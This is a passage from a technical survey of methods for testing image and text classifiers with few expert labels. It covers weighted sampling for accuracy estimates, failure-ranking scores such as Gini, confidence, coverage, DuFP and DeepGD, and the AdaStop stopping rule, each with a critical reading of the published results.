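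The choice of surrogate greatly affected the estimates. In another experiment, the team trained a network on only 250 clothing pictures and selected inputs using that network's own uncertainty, which gave worse estimates than random sampling. A random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, was the best surrogate in that experiment, even though it took less computation than the alternatives and was not necessarily more accurate. It made different mistakes from the network, so it could reveal some of the errors the network made confidently. In tests on CIFAR-10, a group of five networks was also a better surrogate than one larger network.

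Training such a surrogate requires labeled data similar to the network's training data, which the buyer of a closed product often lacks. Kossen and colleagues advise against relying on the tested network's uncertainty estimates unless there is strong reason to trust them.

### DeepEST and the case against representative samples

Guerriero and colleagues object that representative samples waste labels on correct outputs when the tester also wants to find failures. They call this the imitation bias of operational testing. They also argue that a sample that imitates the expected inputs will overestimate accuracy if the inputs later change.

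The first part of the objection is sound for a developer who wants to retrain the network. The second part is weaker, because a weighted sample from an outdated pool also estimates accuracy on that pool, however many failures the sample contains.

Guerriero and colleagues' method, DeepEST, picks its first input at random. Each later draw has an 80% probability of using a warning score and is otherwise random. The score-based draws favor inputs beyond a threshold, such as those with less than 70% confidence. In the published formula, the probabilities depend only on the scores and on which inputs are already in the sample. A tester could therefore draw all the inputs first and send them to the experts in one batch, although Guerriero and colleagues call the sampling adaptive. DeepEST's estimator is the same as the plain estimator of Farquhar and colleagues.

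The team tested five networks with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. One version of DeepEST used confidence alone, two used surprise alone, and a fourth multiplied confidence by 1 minus a rescaled surprise value. The table gives the average number of failures found and the variance ratios, converted from the paper's figures for relative precision.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Failures: random | Failures: confidence | Failures: combined | Variance ratio: confidence | Variance ratio: combined |
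|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 99.1% | 2 | 45 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 3 | 65 | 24 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 13 | 85 | 25 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 38 | 106 | 71 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57 | 131 | 109 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

DeepEST with confidence found by far the most failures, but its accuracy estimates were worse than those from random sampling on all five networks. DeepEST with the combined score found fewer failures and gave better estimates on three of the five. According to the abstract, DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times more failures with similar precision, but no version achieved both on every network. With only 30 runs, the variance ratio between two equally good methods can easily fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

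The results for CN5 suggest why finding many failures did not ensure a good estimate of accuracy. DeepEST with confidence found an average of 44.6 of the network's 95 failures, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so it probably labeled nearly every input below the confidence threshold in every run. The other half of the failures lay above the threshold, where only random draws could find them, and each one found had a large weight in the estimate.

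### Eight techniques compared

*DeepSample*, a later study by the same team, compared eight ways of selecting inputs. It covered nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, with 50 to 800 labels and up to three warning scores per technique. Each combination ran 30 times, for 33,000 runs in total. The table shows the average number of failures each technique found with 200 labels, with confidence as the score for techniques that use one.

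| Technique | How it selects inputs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Same chance for every input | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| Cross-entropy sampling | Matches the network's internal values | 16 | 56 | 70 |
| Gradient-based | Ten score groups, next label where it should reduce the variance most | 28 | 68 | 86 |
| Stratified | Ten score groups, more labels where scores vary more | 38 | 79 | 109 |
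| Two-stage unequal | Draws a group by its total score, then any input in it | 70 | 109 | 142 |
| Simple unequal | Draws inputs in proportion to their scores | 70 | 107 | 144 |
| Rao–Hartley–Cochran | Splits the pool at random, then draws one input per part by score | 71 | 106 | 142 |
| DeepEST | Mixes score-based and random draws | 81 | 109 | 136 |

The differences were much smaller for estimating accuracy. In pairwise statistical tests, most techniques did about as well as random sampling, but DeepEST and two-stage unequal sampling did worse. Stratified sampling was the most consistent, ranking among the three most precise techniques in 22 of 24 comparisons, compared with 12 for random sampling.

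Two-stage sampling occasionally produced estimates that were far off because the network had failed on inputs where its confidence was high. The method draws a group according to the group's total score, and the scores in a confident group are all close to zero. If a group contained 60% of the pool but only 0.5% of the total score, a failure drawn from it would have a weight of 120 and move an estimate from 200 labels by 60 points. In three cases, the error was larger with 800 labels than with 50. The method's median error often looked normal.

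*DeepSample* recommends simple unequal sampling as a compromise between estimating accuracy and finding failures, and the variance formula supports this. If 1 minus the confidence is the true probability of failure, sampling in proportion to it gives the same variance as random sampling. On the MNIST networks, the technique found almost five times as many failures with the same number of labels. A tester can therefore get both an accuracy estimate and failures to study without extra labels, provided the confidence is reliable. If the network often fails with high confidence, the weights make the estimate worse.

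### Larger savings at Amazon

Two years later, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro reported much larger gains in precision from a method called stratified importance sampling. It divides the pool into groups, for example by predicted class, and gives each group a quota proportional to its size. Within each group, the tester draws inputs with probabilities proportional to a warning score raised to a power α, such as 0.5 (the square root). The estimate corrects for these unequal probabilities.

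They report efficiency relative to random sampling, which is the inverse of the variance ratio. With 100 labels on MNIST, where their network was wrong on 1% of the images, the efficiency was 8.97 with α = 0.25 and 14.36 with α = 0.5. The variance ratios are therefore 0.11 and 0.07. With α = 0.5, the 100 labels are as informative as about 1,400 random ones, and the estimate's typical error falls from 1.0 percentage point to 0.26.

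The table below gives the variance ratios on all six datasets, with and without the groups. Only the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models are neural networks.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Unequal probabilities only | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary cases | 0.44% | 500 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, α = 0.5 | 0.99% | 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Breast tumors | 2.46% | 50 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Pen-written digits, α = 0.5 | 3.78% | 80 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
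| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 750 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Credit defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

On CIFAR-10, grouping the pictures by brightness gave a ratio of 0.63, and grouping them by predicted class gave 0.50. Most of the gain on MNIST came from the unequal probabilities, since grouping alone did no better than random sampling. For the breast tumors, the score predicted the errors poorly, and grouping prevented a loss. Grouping can also do harm, as it did with the pen-written digits, because fixed quotas stop the tester from labeling more inputs from the groups with the most failures.

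Some of these figures are probably too favorable. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared several scores, powers and groupings on pools with known labels, which a tester with an unlabeled pool can't do. The result for credit defaults, at 500 labels, was the best of eight budgets. At 600 labels, the ratio was 1.15, slightly worse than random sampling.

They also tested an adaptive method that updates its probabilities as labels arrive, and conclude that it did better on MNIST. It did better than their fixed probabilities at α = 0.25, but at α = 0.5 the fixed probabilities gave a smaller error at every budget they report, from 100 to 600 labels. Choosing a good power reduced the error more than adapting the probabilities did, and it doesn't require the experts to work in several rounds.

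### When are the gains large?

One explanation for the different results is that unequal sampling helps most when failures are rare and the score is informative. A simple case shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a score marks a share f of the pool as suspicious, and all the failures lie in that part. A tester who knew this would label only suspicious inputs, with a variance ratio of

(f − e)/(1 − e)

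If 1% of the outputs are wrong and all the failures lie in 5% of the pool, the ratio is 0.04. If 19% are wrong and the failures lie in half the pool, it is 0.38. The suspicious part can't be smaller than the number of failures it contains, so frequent failures limit the possible gain. But if the score is useless, f is 1 and there is no gain, however rare the failures are.

The Amazon results fit this explanation reasonably well. The two datasets with error rates of about 19% show modest gains at best, and the two with the lowest error rates show the largest. The breast tumor model was also wrong on only 2.5% of its inputs, but sampling with unequal probabilities made its estimate slightly worse because the score predicted its errors poorly. DeepEST's results are also consistent with the explanation. With the combined score, its variance ratios were lowest on the two MNIST networks, which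 failed on about 1% of their inputs.

Rarity explains only part of the difference from *DeepSample*. *DeepSample* trained its MNIST networks on only 7,000 images, so they had error rates of 5% to 10%. These rates leave less room for improvement than a 1% error rate, but still a good deal. If all the failures of a network with a 7% error rate lay in 30% of the pool, the ratio could be as low as 0.25.

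The selection rule probably matters more. Simple unequal sampling in *DeepSample* used 1 minus the confidence rather than the square root of that score. By the variance formula, this gives no gain in precision even if the confidence is perfectly accurate, whereas the square root gives the largest possible gain. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's results for the pen-written digits agree with this. With 80 labels and no groups, the variance ratio was 0.61 with the score itself and 0.29 with its square root. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by running the same comparison on the *DeepSample* networks.

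*DeepSample* repeated each experiment 30 times, whereas the Amazon results come from 250 to 1,000 simulations per setting. *DeepSample* also used tests based on ranks, which can easily miss a moderate reduction in variance, so its findings of "no significant difference" don't mean that the techniques were equally precise.

For a tester with no labels yet, a sensible default is to make each input's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its estimated failure probability, with a minimum chance for every input. This gives up some of the possible gain in precision but limits the loss if the estimates are wrong. If the minimum is a fifth of the uniform rate and the sample is a small part of the pool, the variance is at most about five times that of random sampling.

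### Repairing a sample chosen without known probabilities

Sometimes the labels already exist, but nobody recorded how likely each input was to be selected. For example, experts may have labeled the inputs that looked most useful for training, and the organization now wants to estimate accuracy from the same labels. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested whether weights estimated afterwards can correct the bias in such a sample.

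The experiments used a network that identifies where a recording was made, such as in a park or on a bus. From a pool of 1,620 ten-second recordings from 15 kinds of places, the researchers selected between 50 and 1,550 in five ways: at random, or by choosing the recordings with the least confident outputs, those farthest from the recordings already selected, distant recordings in densely filled regions, or the central recording of each cluster. They repeated every experiment 500 times.

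The weight of a labeled recording is the density of the pool around it divided by the density of the labeled sample. If a region contains 4% of the pool but 10% of the sample, each recording from it gets a weight of 0.4. The accuracy estimate is then Σ wᵢzᵢ/Σ wᵢ. The team measured similarity by the values in the network's last hidden layer and estimated the weights in three ways:

- Kernel density estimation reduces the 100 values to eight and models the two densities separately.
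- Logistic regression learns to tell the pool from the sample and converts its probabilities into weights.
- The nearest-neighbor method compares a recording's average distance to its neighbors in the sample with its average distance to its neighbors in the pool.

All three methods helped when the sample consisted of recordings far from one another. The uncorrected accuracy estimate was too low for these samples, and logistic regression brought it close to the true value with up to 300 labels. When the sample consisted of the central recordings of clusters, logistic regression made the estimate much too high, but the other two methods worked well. On random samples, which need no correction, those two methods made the estimate slightly too high when there were few labels.

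A tester can't tell from the labeled sample which correction to trust, because the best one depended on how the team had chosen the recordings. The researchers knew which estimates were right only because they had labels for the whole pool. They argue that random sampling is unreliable in practice because its results vary so much between runs. That is a fair complaint about small samples, but a tester can calculate this variation from the labels, unlike the error left by an imperfect correction.

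None of the methods could correct for sampling only the least confident outputs. The confident recordings could not be selected, so there were no labels from them to give more weight to. Using similarity in the hidden layer doesn't solve this either, because two recordings can have similar internal values but different confidence, and the network is more likely to be right on the confident one.

A small random sample from the unlabeled rest can make such labels useful again. Suppose experts have already labeled the 200 least confident inputs in a pool of 10,000 and found 100 failures. The tester draws another 200 at random from the remaining 9,800, and the network is wrong on four of them, or 2%. The estimated error rate for the whole pool is

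(100 + 9,800 × 0.02)/10,000 = 2.96%

The margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. It comes entirely from the new sample, because the earlier labels cover every input in their part of the pool.

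## Labelling to find failures, and when to stop

A developer who plans to retrain a network needs to find failures and may not need an accuracy figure. The fastest way to find them is to rank the pool by a warning score and have experts label the inputs from the top down. Weighted random sampling also finds failures, but it uses some of the labels on confident outputs to keep the accuracy estimate unbiased.

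### Ranking and selecting

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. Prioritization ranks the whole pool, so the tester can stop labelling at any point. Selection picks n inputs for a fixed budget. Every ranking also gives a selection, because the tester can take the first n inputs, but some selection methods score a set as a whole and produce no ranking.

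The usual measure for a ranking is the average percentage of fault detection, or APFD, which comes from ordinary software testing. Despite its name, it counts failures. If the M failures in a pool of N inputs are at positions t₁ to t_M, then

APFD = 1 − (t₁ + … + t_M)/(N·M) + 1/(2N)

Suppose a pool of ten inputs contains three failures, and a ranking puts them first, second and fifth. The positions add up to 8, so the APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 = 0.78. A random order scores 0.5 on average. With M failures among N inputs, a perfect order scores 1 − M/(2N), which is 0.85 here, so no ranking can score close to 1 when a large share of the inputs are failures. Some researchers therefore rescale the measure so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

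Researchers score selection by dividing the number of failures found by the most that the budget allowed, which is the smaller of n and M. With 200 labels and 800 failures in the pool, finding 100 failures gives a score of 0.5. This measure suits a tester with a fixed budget better than APFD does. APFD rewards moving a failure from position 5,100 to 5,000 as much as moving one from 250 to 150, but a tester with 200 labels benefits only from the second change.

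### Why these labels give no accuracy figure

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, tested an image classifier on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. The classifier got 1,196 wrong, an accuracy of 88.0%. The team ranked the pictures by Gini score, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, and worked down the list. The first 2,348 pictures contained 945 of the failures. A tester who estimated accuracy from those pictures alone would report 59.8%.

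Weights can't correct this sample, because the other 7,652 pictures had no chance of selection. (The network failed on 251 of them, or 3.3%.) The tester can conclude only that accuracy is at most 90.55%, because 945 of the 10,000 pictures are known failures. To estimate accuracy, the tester would also have to label a random sample of the remaining pictures.

The apparent accuracy also falls as the warning score improves. A perfect score would put all 1,196 failures first, so the tester would measure an accuracy of 0% until all of them had been labelled. A team that switches to a better score between two tests could therefore conclude that its network has become worse.

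### Neuron coverage

When *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ranking inputs by the Gini score, the main alternatives came from ordinary software testing. Software testers measure coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests runs. They try to reach every line because tests can't reveal a bug in a line that none of them runs.

Neuron coverage applies this idea to networks. In the simplest version, an input covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's value above a threshold. Another version divides the range of values each neuron had during training into sections and counts the sections reached. Others count values outside that range, or the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer. A tester can then label the inputs with the highest individual coverage first, or repeatedly pick the input that adds the most coverage to those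 already chosen.

Feng and colleagues compared these methods with the Gini score on eight networks and four image collections. They give full results for one network, which reads the MNIST digits. On that network, the Gini ranking had a rescaled APFD of 0.984, and the best coverage method reached 0.658. Some coverage methods did worse than a random order, and the one that counts the k most active neurons scored 0.023 because it put nearly all the failures last. The Gini ranking took half a second, while one coverage method needed nine and a half hours.

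Part of the reason is that a few pictures can reach the maximum coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, 22 pictures covered as many neurons as all 10,000 did, and with a threshold of zero, a single picture was enough. After that, no picture adds coverage, so the method has to fall back on each picture's individual coverage. This doesn't help when coverage is measured by the k most active neurons in each layer, because every picture covers exactly k of them.

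More fundamentally, coverage has little to do with whether the output is right. In an ordinary program, different inputs run different lines, and a faulty line affects only the inputs that run it. In a typical image classifier, every picture passes through the same neurons with the same weights, and an unusual combination of neuron values can lead to a right answer as well as a wrong one. Early support for coverage relied heavily on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. These do raise coverage, but that doesn't show that high coverage leads testers to failures among ordinary inputs.

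*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined whether samples of unaltered pictures with higher coverage contained more distinct groups of failures. The researchers drew 60 random samples at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures. For one CIFAR-10 network, six of the seven coverage measures showed no statistically significant correlation with the number of failure groups at any size. The seventh did at three sizes, but the correlation was never above 0.36.

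### Confidence works as well as the Gini score

The 2019 comparison showed that the Gini score beats coverage, but not that it beats simpler scores. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with 39 methods on three image collections and a set of film reviews. They trained every network 100 times because chance in training can change the results. Including the retraining experiments, the study used 32,200 models. The table gives the APFD on clean test data as a percentage, without rescaling.

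| Ranking by | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (best of eight versions) | 56.89 | 50.48 | 50.36 | 60.09 |
| Surprise, measured by distance | 92.48 | 76.71 | 61.17 | 66.20 |
| Gini score | 98.22 | 86.35 | 70.89 | 73.52 |
| Confidence | 98.22 | 86.42 | 70.81 | 73.52 |

The results confirm that the Gini score is much better than coverage and better than surprise. But the simplest score, 1 minus the confidence, does just as well as Gini, with no statistically significant difference between them. For the film reviews, the two had to give identical results because there are only two classes.

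Weiss and Tonella also found a flaw in the original tests with adversarial images. Many attacks alter a picture just enough to change the predicted class, which leaves the wrong class only slightly ahead of the right one. The Gini score is high in this situation, so these failures are easy to find. When Weiss and Tonella used digits with realistic damage such as blur and noise, the APFD was 87.8%, compared with more than 98% in the original study.

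The benefit for retraining also shrank. Feng and colleagues added the top 10% of the ranked adversarial pictures to the training data. Accuracy on other adversarial pictures rose to an average of 96% with the Gini ranking and 83% to 85% with coverage, but they did not test how much random pictures would have helped. Weiss and Tonella made that comparison with a more realistic mix of inputs. Choosing by Gini score instead of at random improved the retrained networks by 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points. On clean data, the improvement was never above 0.2 points, which is hardly enough to justify a special selection method if retraining is the only purpose.

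### Uncertain successes and confident failures

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared eight failure-seeking methods on ten image classifiers, labelling 10% of the pool. Confidence and the Gini score again did best, finding on average 70% and 69% of the failures that could be found with that many labels, while random sampling found 14%.

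One of the more elaborate methods can find far fewer failures than selecting inputs by confidence. It groups inputs by the two classes the network scores highest and takes some from each group. With ten classes there are 90 groups, and the method worked almost as well as confidence on the digits. With 100 classes there are 9,900 groups, far more than the number of labels, and on one CIFAR-100 network the method found 15% of the possible failures, compared with 65% for confidence.

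The team then made two kinds of difficult pictures by slightly changing brightness, contrast, blur and noise. The network classified the first kind correctly but with great uncertainty. When the team added as many of these as the tester had labels, the score for ranking by confidence fell from 70% to 9%, below that of random sampling, because these correctly classified pictures took most of the top places in the ranking.

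The second kind consisted of pictures that the network got wrong with high confidence. Ranking by confidence or Gini score found none of these, while random sampling found 9%, about as expected from labelling a tenth of the pool. Ranking by surprise, which doesn't depend on confidence, also found only 9%.

A method's loss in these tests is a poor guide to its performance in practice, because the researchers built the pictures to defeat it and chose how many to add. The published average loss of 39.8% for confident failures is also doubtful, since the starting scores of two methods differ between the paper's tables. The weakness is still real, because most of the strokes that BrainScan missed in Plovdiv had scores well below the uncertain middle of the scale, and a tester who labeled only uncertain scans would have overlooked them.

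### Combining ambiguity and atypicality

In September 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues published DuFP, a method meant to catch some of these confident failures. It uses two warning scores. Ambiguity is high when an input lies between two classes. Atypicality is high when the input is unlike the training examples of its predicted class, even if it isn't close to any other class.

DuFP computes both from the values in the network's last hidden layer. For each class, it measures the distance from the new input to the class's k-th nearest training example, where k is larger for larger classes. If the layer has d neurons, the estimated density of the class around the input is proportional to 1/rᵈ, where r is this distance. The method then proceeds as follows:

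1. Multiply each class's density by the class's share of the training data, which gives its relative probability.
2. Divide the figure for the strongest competing class by the figure for the predicted class. This is the ambiguity.
3. Take 1 divided by the density of the predicted class. This is the atypicality.
4. Take the logarithm of both scores, rescale each to run from 0 to 1 over the pool, and add them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

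Suppose there are only two neurons and two equally common classes. One input is at distance 1.0 from the predicted class and 1.1 from the other. Its ambiguity is (1.0/1.1)² = 0.83, so the two classes are almost equally plausible. A second input is at distances 5 and 10, which gives an ambiguity of 0.25. A score based on ambiguity alone would treat this second input as fairly safe, even though the predicted class is 25 times less dense around it than around the first.

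The team tested DuFP on four image collections and two text collections, each with clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs. Compared with 22 other methods, it had the highest APFD in 14 of these 18 settings and the second highest in the other four. The next best methods were again simple. Entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are, and the gap between the two largest probabilities both did at least as well on average as recent specialized methods.

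The improvement over the Gini score depends heavily on the kind of input. Averaged over the six collections, the APFD rose as follows:

| Inputs | Gini score | DuFP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.4 | 87.7 | 2.4 |
| Corrupted | 75.4 | 76.9 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial | 65.7 | 72.4 | 6.7 |

A gain of 2.4 points is modest but consistent, and means that the average failure comes 240 places earlier in a pool of 10,000. Most of the adversarial gain comes from three image collections on which the Gini score did no better than a random order. Feng and colleagues found the opposite with adversarial images. The results probably differ because some attacks continue until the network is confident in the wrong class. The gain was smallest on corrupted inputs, which are a better model of a new camera or a different hospital than adversarial inputs are.

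Li, Chen and colleagues also report that DuFP is far better than surprise, but they converted surprise into a form of coverage before ranking. Weiss and Tonella had found that ranking this way is often less effective than ranking by surprise directly.

DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes to rank a pool, so running it costs little compared with expert labels. Its main limitation is that, like surprise, it needs the training data and the network's internal values, which the buyer of a closed product doesn't have.

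### Different failures with the same cause

The rankings described so far count every failure equally. A developer may learn more from ten different failures than from a hundred pictures of the same white cat misclassified as a dog. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore designed DeepGD to find as many distinct faults as possible. It searches for a set of inputs that have a high average Gini score and differ from one another.

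To measure how different the inputs are, DeepGD passes each picture through VGG-16, a network trained on a large general image collection, and uses the resulting values as a description of the picture. It doesn't need the tested network's internal values. If the matrix F contains one such description per row, the geometric diversity of the set is

GD = det(F Fᵀ)

This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the descriptions span. For two pictures described by (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are more alike, it is 0.36, and for two identical pictures it is 0. The measure fails if the set contains more pictures than each description has values, because the determinant is then always zero.

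There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising solutions:

1. Start with 700 random sets of n inputs.
2. Combine pairs of sets by joining the inputs with the highest Gini scores from each. The leftovers form a second new set, and random inputs replace any duplicates.
3. In most of the new sets, look at the 2% of inputs with the lowest Gini scores and replace the half of them that add least to the diversity.
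4. Keep the best sets and repeat for 300 rounds.
5. From the sets that offer the best trade-offs between the two aims, choose the one closest to the highest Gini score and the highest diversity found.

To count faults, the researchers used all the labels and grouped the failures. They described each failure by its VGG-16 values, its true class and the class the network predicted, then used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. Each group counts as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. The table shows the percentage of the possible faults that each method found with 100 labels.

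| Network and dataset | Random | Confidence | Gini score | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 55 | 54 | 59 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 11 | 52 | 56 | 57 |
| LeNet1, MNIST | 12 | 41 | 28 | 42 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 13 | 35 | 34 | 40 |
| LeNet4, Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| LeNet5, SVHN (house numbers) | 11 | 43 | 43 | 47 |

DeepGD did at least as well as every other method, including one that the table leaves out. It beat the next best by two percentage points on average and by four at most. The coverage methods found between 4% and 25% of the faults.

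In all 18 comparisons, with 100, 300 or 500 labels, ranking by confidence was at most five points behind DeepGD. A tester who always uses confidence loses little, and the ranking takes seconds instead of several minutes. These figures don't quite support Aghababaeyan and colleagues' view that DeepGD is the only method they can confidently recommend. They argue that the second-best method changes from network to network and that a tester can't know in advance which alternative will do badly.

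Searching for variety can also lower the share of failures among the chosen pictures. When Shen and colleagues tried DeepGD on their CIFAR-10 network, 43% of the first 1,200 pictures were failures, compared with 49% of the first 1,330 using the Gini score alone. Accepting the lower rate is reasonable for a developer who wants to find different causes of failure, but only if the groups correspond to causes.

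### Are the groups really faults?

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* introduced this way of counting faults and also tested it. For each of the ten largest groups of failures, the researchers retrained two CIFAR-10 networks with 85% of the group added to the training data, then tested them on the remaining 15%. If the failures in a group have a common cause, training on some of them should fix the others.

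On average, retraining with failures from one group corrected 67% of that group's held-out failures in one network and 69% in the other. It also corrected 28% and 30% of the failures in other groups. The failures within a group therefore have something in common, but the groups are not separate faults in the way that two faulty lines of code are. Retraining without adding any failures would show how many of the corrections in other groups came from retraining alone.

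The groups might also mostly reflect which classes the network confuses. Each failure's description includes the true and predicted classes, and a network with ten classes can confuse them in 90 ways. Adding pictures of cats that the network took for dogs to the training data will help with other such cats, whatever caused the original mistakes. Evidence from the largest groups also doesn't show whether the failures within each of the many small groups share a cause.

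The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because DeepGD chooses pictures that differ in their VGG-16 features and the fault count groups failures by the same features. The researchers checked for one form of this problem by grouping the whole test set, successes included. Random samples that covered more of these groups did not contain more faults, so variety among pictures in general doesn't automatically raise the fault count. But the check doesn't show that a count based on other features, or on people's judgment of what went wrong, would favor DeepGD.

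The retraining results avoid this problem because they don't depend on the groups. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 300 selected pictures to the training data and tested the networks on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered pictures. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 points with DeepGD and 7.3 points with selection by confidence, and DeepGD did best on all six networks. The researchers deliberately left some networks slightly undertrained to make room for improvement, and did not include random selection in this comparison. The evidence that variety helps is reasonably good, but it doesn't show that a well-trained network would gain as much.

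### When to stop

A ranking tells the tester what to label next but not when to stop. Shen and colleagues proposed a rule in July 2026 that weighs the cost of a label, c, against the value of finding a failure, v. If the next label has a probability p of revealing a failure, it adds v·p to the benefits and c to the costs, so it is worth buying as long as

p > c/v

If a label costs $1 and finding a failure is worth $20 to the developer, the tester should stop when the chance that the next label reveals a failure falls below 5%. The outlines on a lung study cost about $17, so a 5% threshold there implies that finding a failure is worth about $340. Stopping the first time the chance falls below the threshold is best only if it then stays below, which is plausible when the tester labels in the order given by a good warning score, with the likely failures first.

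The tester doesn't know p, so AdaStop estimates it as the share of failures among the last 20 labels. It starts checking after 50 labels and stops when the estimate falls below c/v. On the earlier CIFAR-10 network, with a threshold of 5%, it stopped after the tester had labelled 23.5% of the pool and found 79% of the failures. Across three image collections and four network designs, the tester labelled 9% to 30% of the pool and found 65% to 84% of the failures.

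Each failure counts as 20 and each label costs 1, so the net value on the first network was 945 × 20 − 2,348 = 16,552. Labelling the whole pool would have given 13,920. The rule therefore does better than labelling everything, but that is an easy comparison to win. The paper also reports the results of other stopping rules with the same ranking:

| The tester stops | Pool labeled | Failures found | Net value |
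|---|---|---|---|
| When the estimate falls below 5% (AdaStop's default) | 23.5% | 79.0% | 16,552 |
| When it is still below 5% after five more labels | 27.6% | 85.4% | 17,659 |
| After 50 labels in a row without a failure | 32.9% | 90.1% | 18,272 |
| After 100 labels in a row without a failure | 56.1% | 98.8% | 18,015 |
| When the upper end of a 90% interval is below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 17,647 |
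| After the whole pool | 100% | 100% | 13,920 |

AdaStop's default rule came last among the five that stopped early, judged by the measure that AdaStop is supposed to maximize. The cause is its window of 20 labels, in which the share of failures can only be 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on. The only value below 0.05 is zero, so every threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 stops the labelling when the last 20 labels contain no failure. Shen and colleagues did find identical results for all these thresholds, but they attribute this to sharp drops in the failure rate. Within this range, changing the costs and values that the rule is meant to weigh does not change when it stops. A developer who values a failure at 100 labels would stop at the same point as one who values it at 20.

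Twenty correct outputs in a row are also weak evidence that failures have become rare. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 60 correct outputs in a row. AdaStop also checks after every label, which gives a lucky run many chances to occur. If 15% of the outputs are wrong, a tester will see 20 correct ones in a row after about 165 labels on average.

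This seems to be what happened. Continuing past AdaStop's stopping point until 50 labels in a row contained no failure took 940 more labels and found 133 more failures. The failure rate over this stretch was 14%, nearly three times the break-even rate. Stopping at AdaStop's point would have been right only if a failure were worth no more than about seven labels.

The effect is even clearer when the tester labels pictures in random order. The failure rate then stays at 12%, so every label is worth buying, but a run of 20 correct outputs still occurs after about 100 labels on average. In the experiment, the rule ended the labelling after about 110.

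A longer window reduces the problem. With a window of 100 labels instead of 20, the same rule labeled 33.2% of the pool and found 90.2% of the failures, for a net value of about 18,250. A tester could set the window to at least about 3 divided by the threshold c/v, which gives 60 labels for a threshold of 5% and 300 for 1%. If experts mislabel 5% of the difficult inputs, false failures alone can keep the observed failure rate near the threshold, and the tester may keep paying for labels that reveal no real failures.

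The rule also assumes that every failure has the same value. If the developer learns nothing new from the hundredth cat mistaken for a dog, the tester has reason to stop earlier than the failure rate suggests. The rule also requires experts to deliver labels one at a time, or in small batches, so that the tester can act on the latest results.

The labels don't show what share of the failures remains, whatever rule the tester uses. Shen and colleagues knew they had found 79% of the failures only because they had labels for the whole pool. On the house numbers, the same rule stopped after 8.6% of the pool and missed about 400 of the 1,159 failures. A tester there would have seen the same 20 correct outputs in a row as on CIFAR-10, and could have learned of the difference only by labelling some inputs that the network was confident about.

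## Replacing some expert labels with predictions

Experts label only the inputs the tester pays for, but a computer can predict the correct label for every input in the pool. The predictions may come from the network's confidence, hand-written rules or a larger model. An accuracy estimate based on these predictions alone has an unknown error. Combining them with expert labels for a random sample can give an unbiased estimate that needs fewer expert labels than random sampling alone.

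### Estimating accuracy from old labels

The crudest estimate that uses no new labels is the network's average confidence over the pool. It is usually too high, because modern networks are overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a correction that uses labeled data from the old setting:

1. On the old data, find the confidence threshold at which the share of inputs below it equals the network's error rate.
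2. In the new pool, take the share of inputs below the same threshold as the predicted error rate.

Suppose the network was wrong on 80 of 1,000 old inputs, and its confidence was below 0.70 on 80 of the 1,000. If 1,500 of 10,000 new inputs fall below 0.70, the predicted accuracy is 85%. The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the network gets wrong, as long as the number of inputs below it still equals the number of errors. In tests with corrupted images, replicated test sets and new subpopulations, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

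A single threshold works less well when some classes are rare. A network trained on few examples of a disease tends to be underconfident about that class and overconfident about the common one, so a correction fitted to the average suits neither class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore correct each class separately in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Their tool, MOVAL, also combines several confidence scores and can estimate sensitivity and precision as well as accuracy. Across six tasks, it reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification and by more than half on segmentation, where a network marks regions in an image.

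Both methods need old labeled data for the same network, which a developer has but the buyer of a closed product often lacks. MOVAL is also meant mainly for changes in how images are acquired. It assumes, for example, that a new scanner changes the image but not whether the patient is ill.

### Why no such method works for every shift

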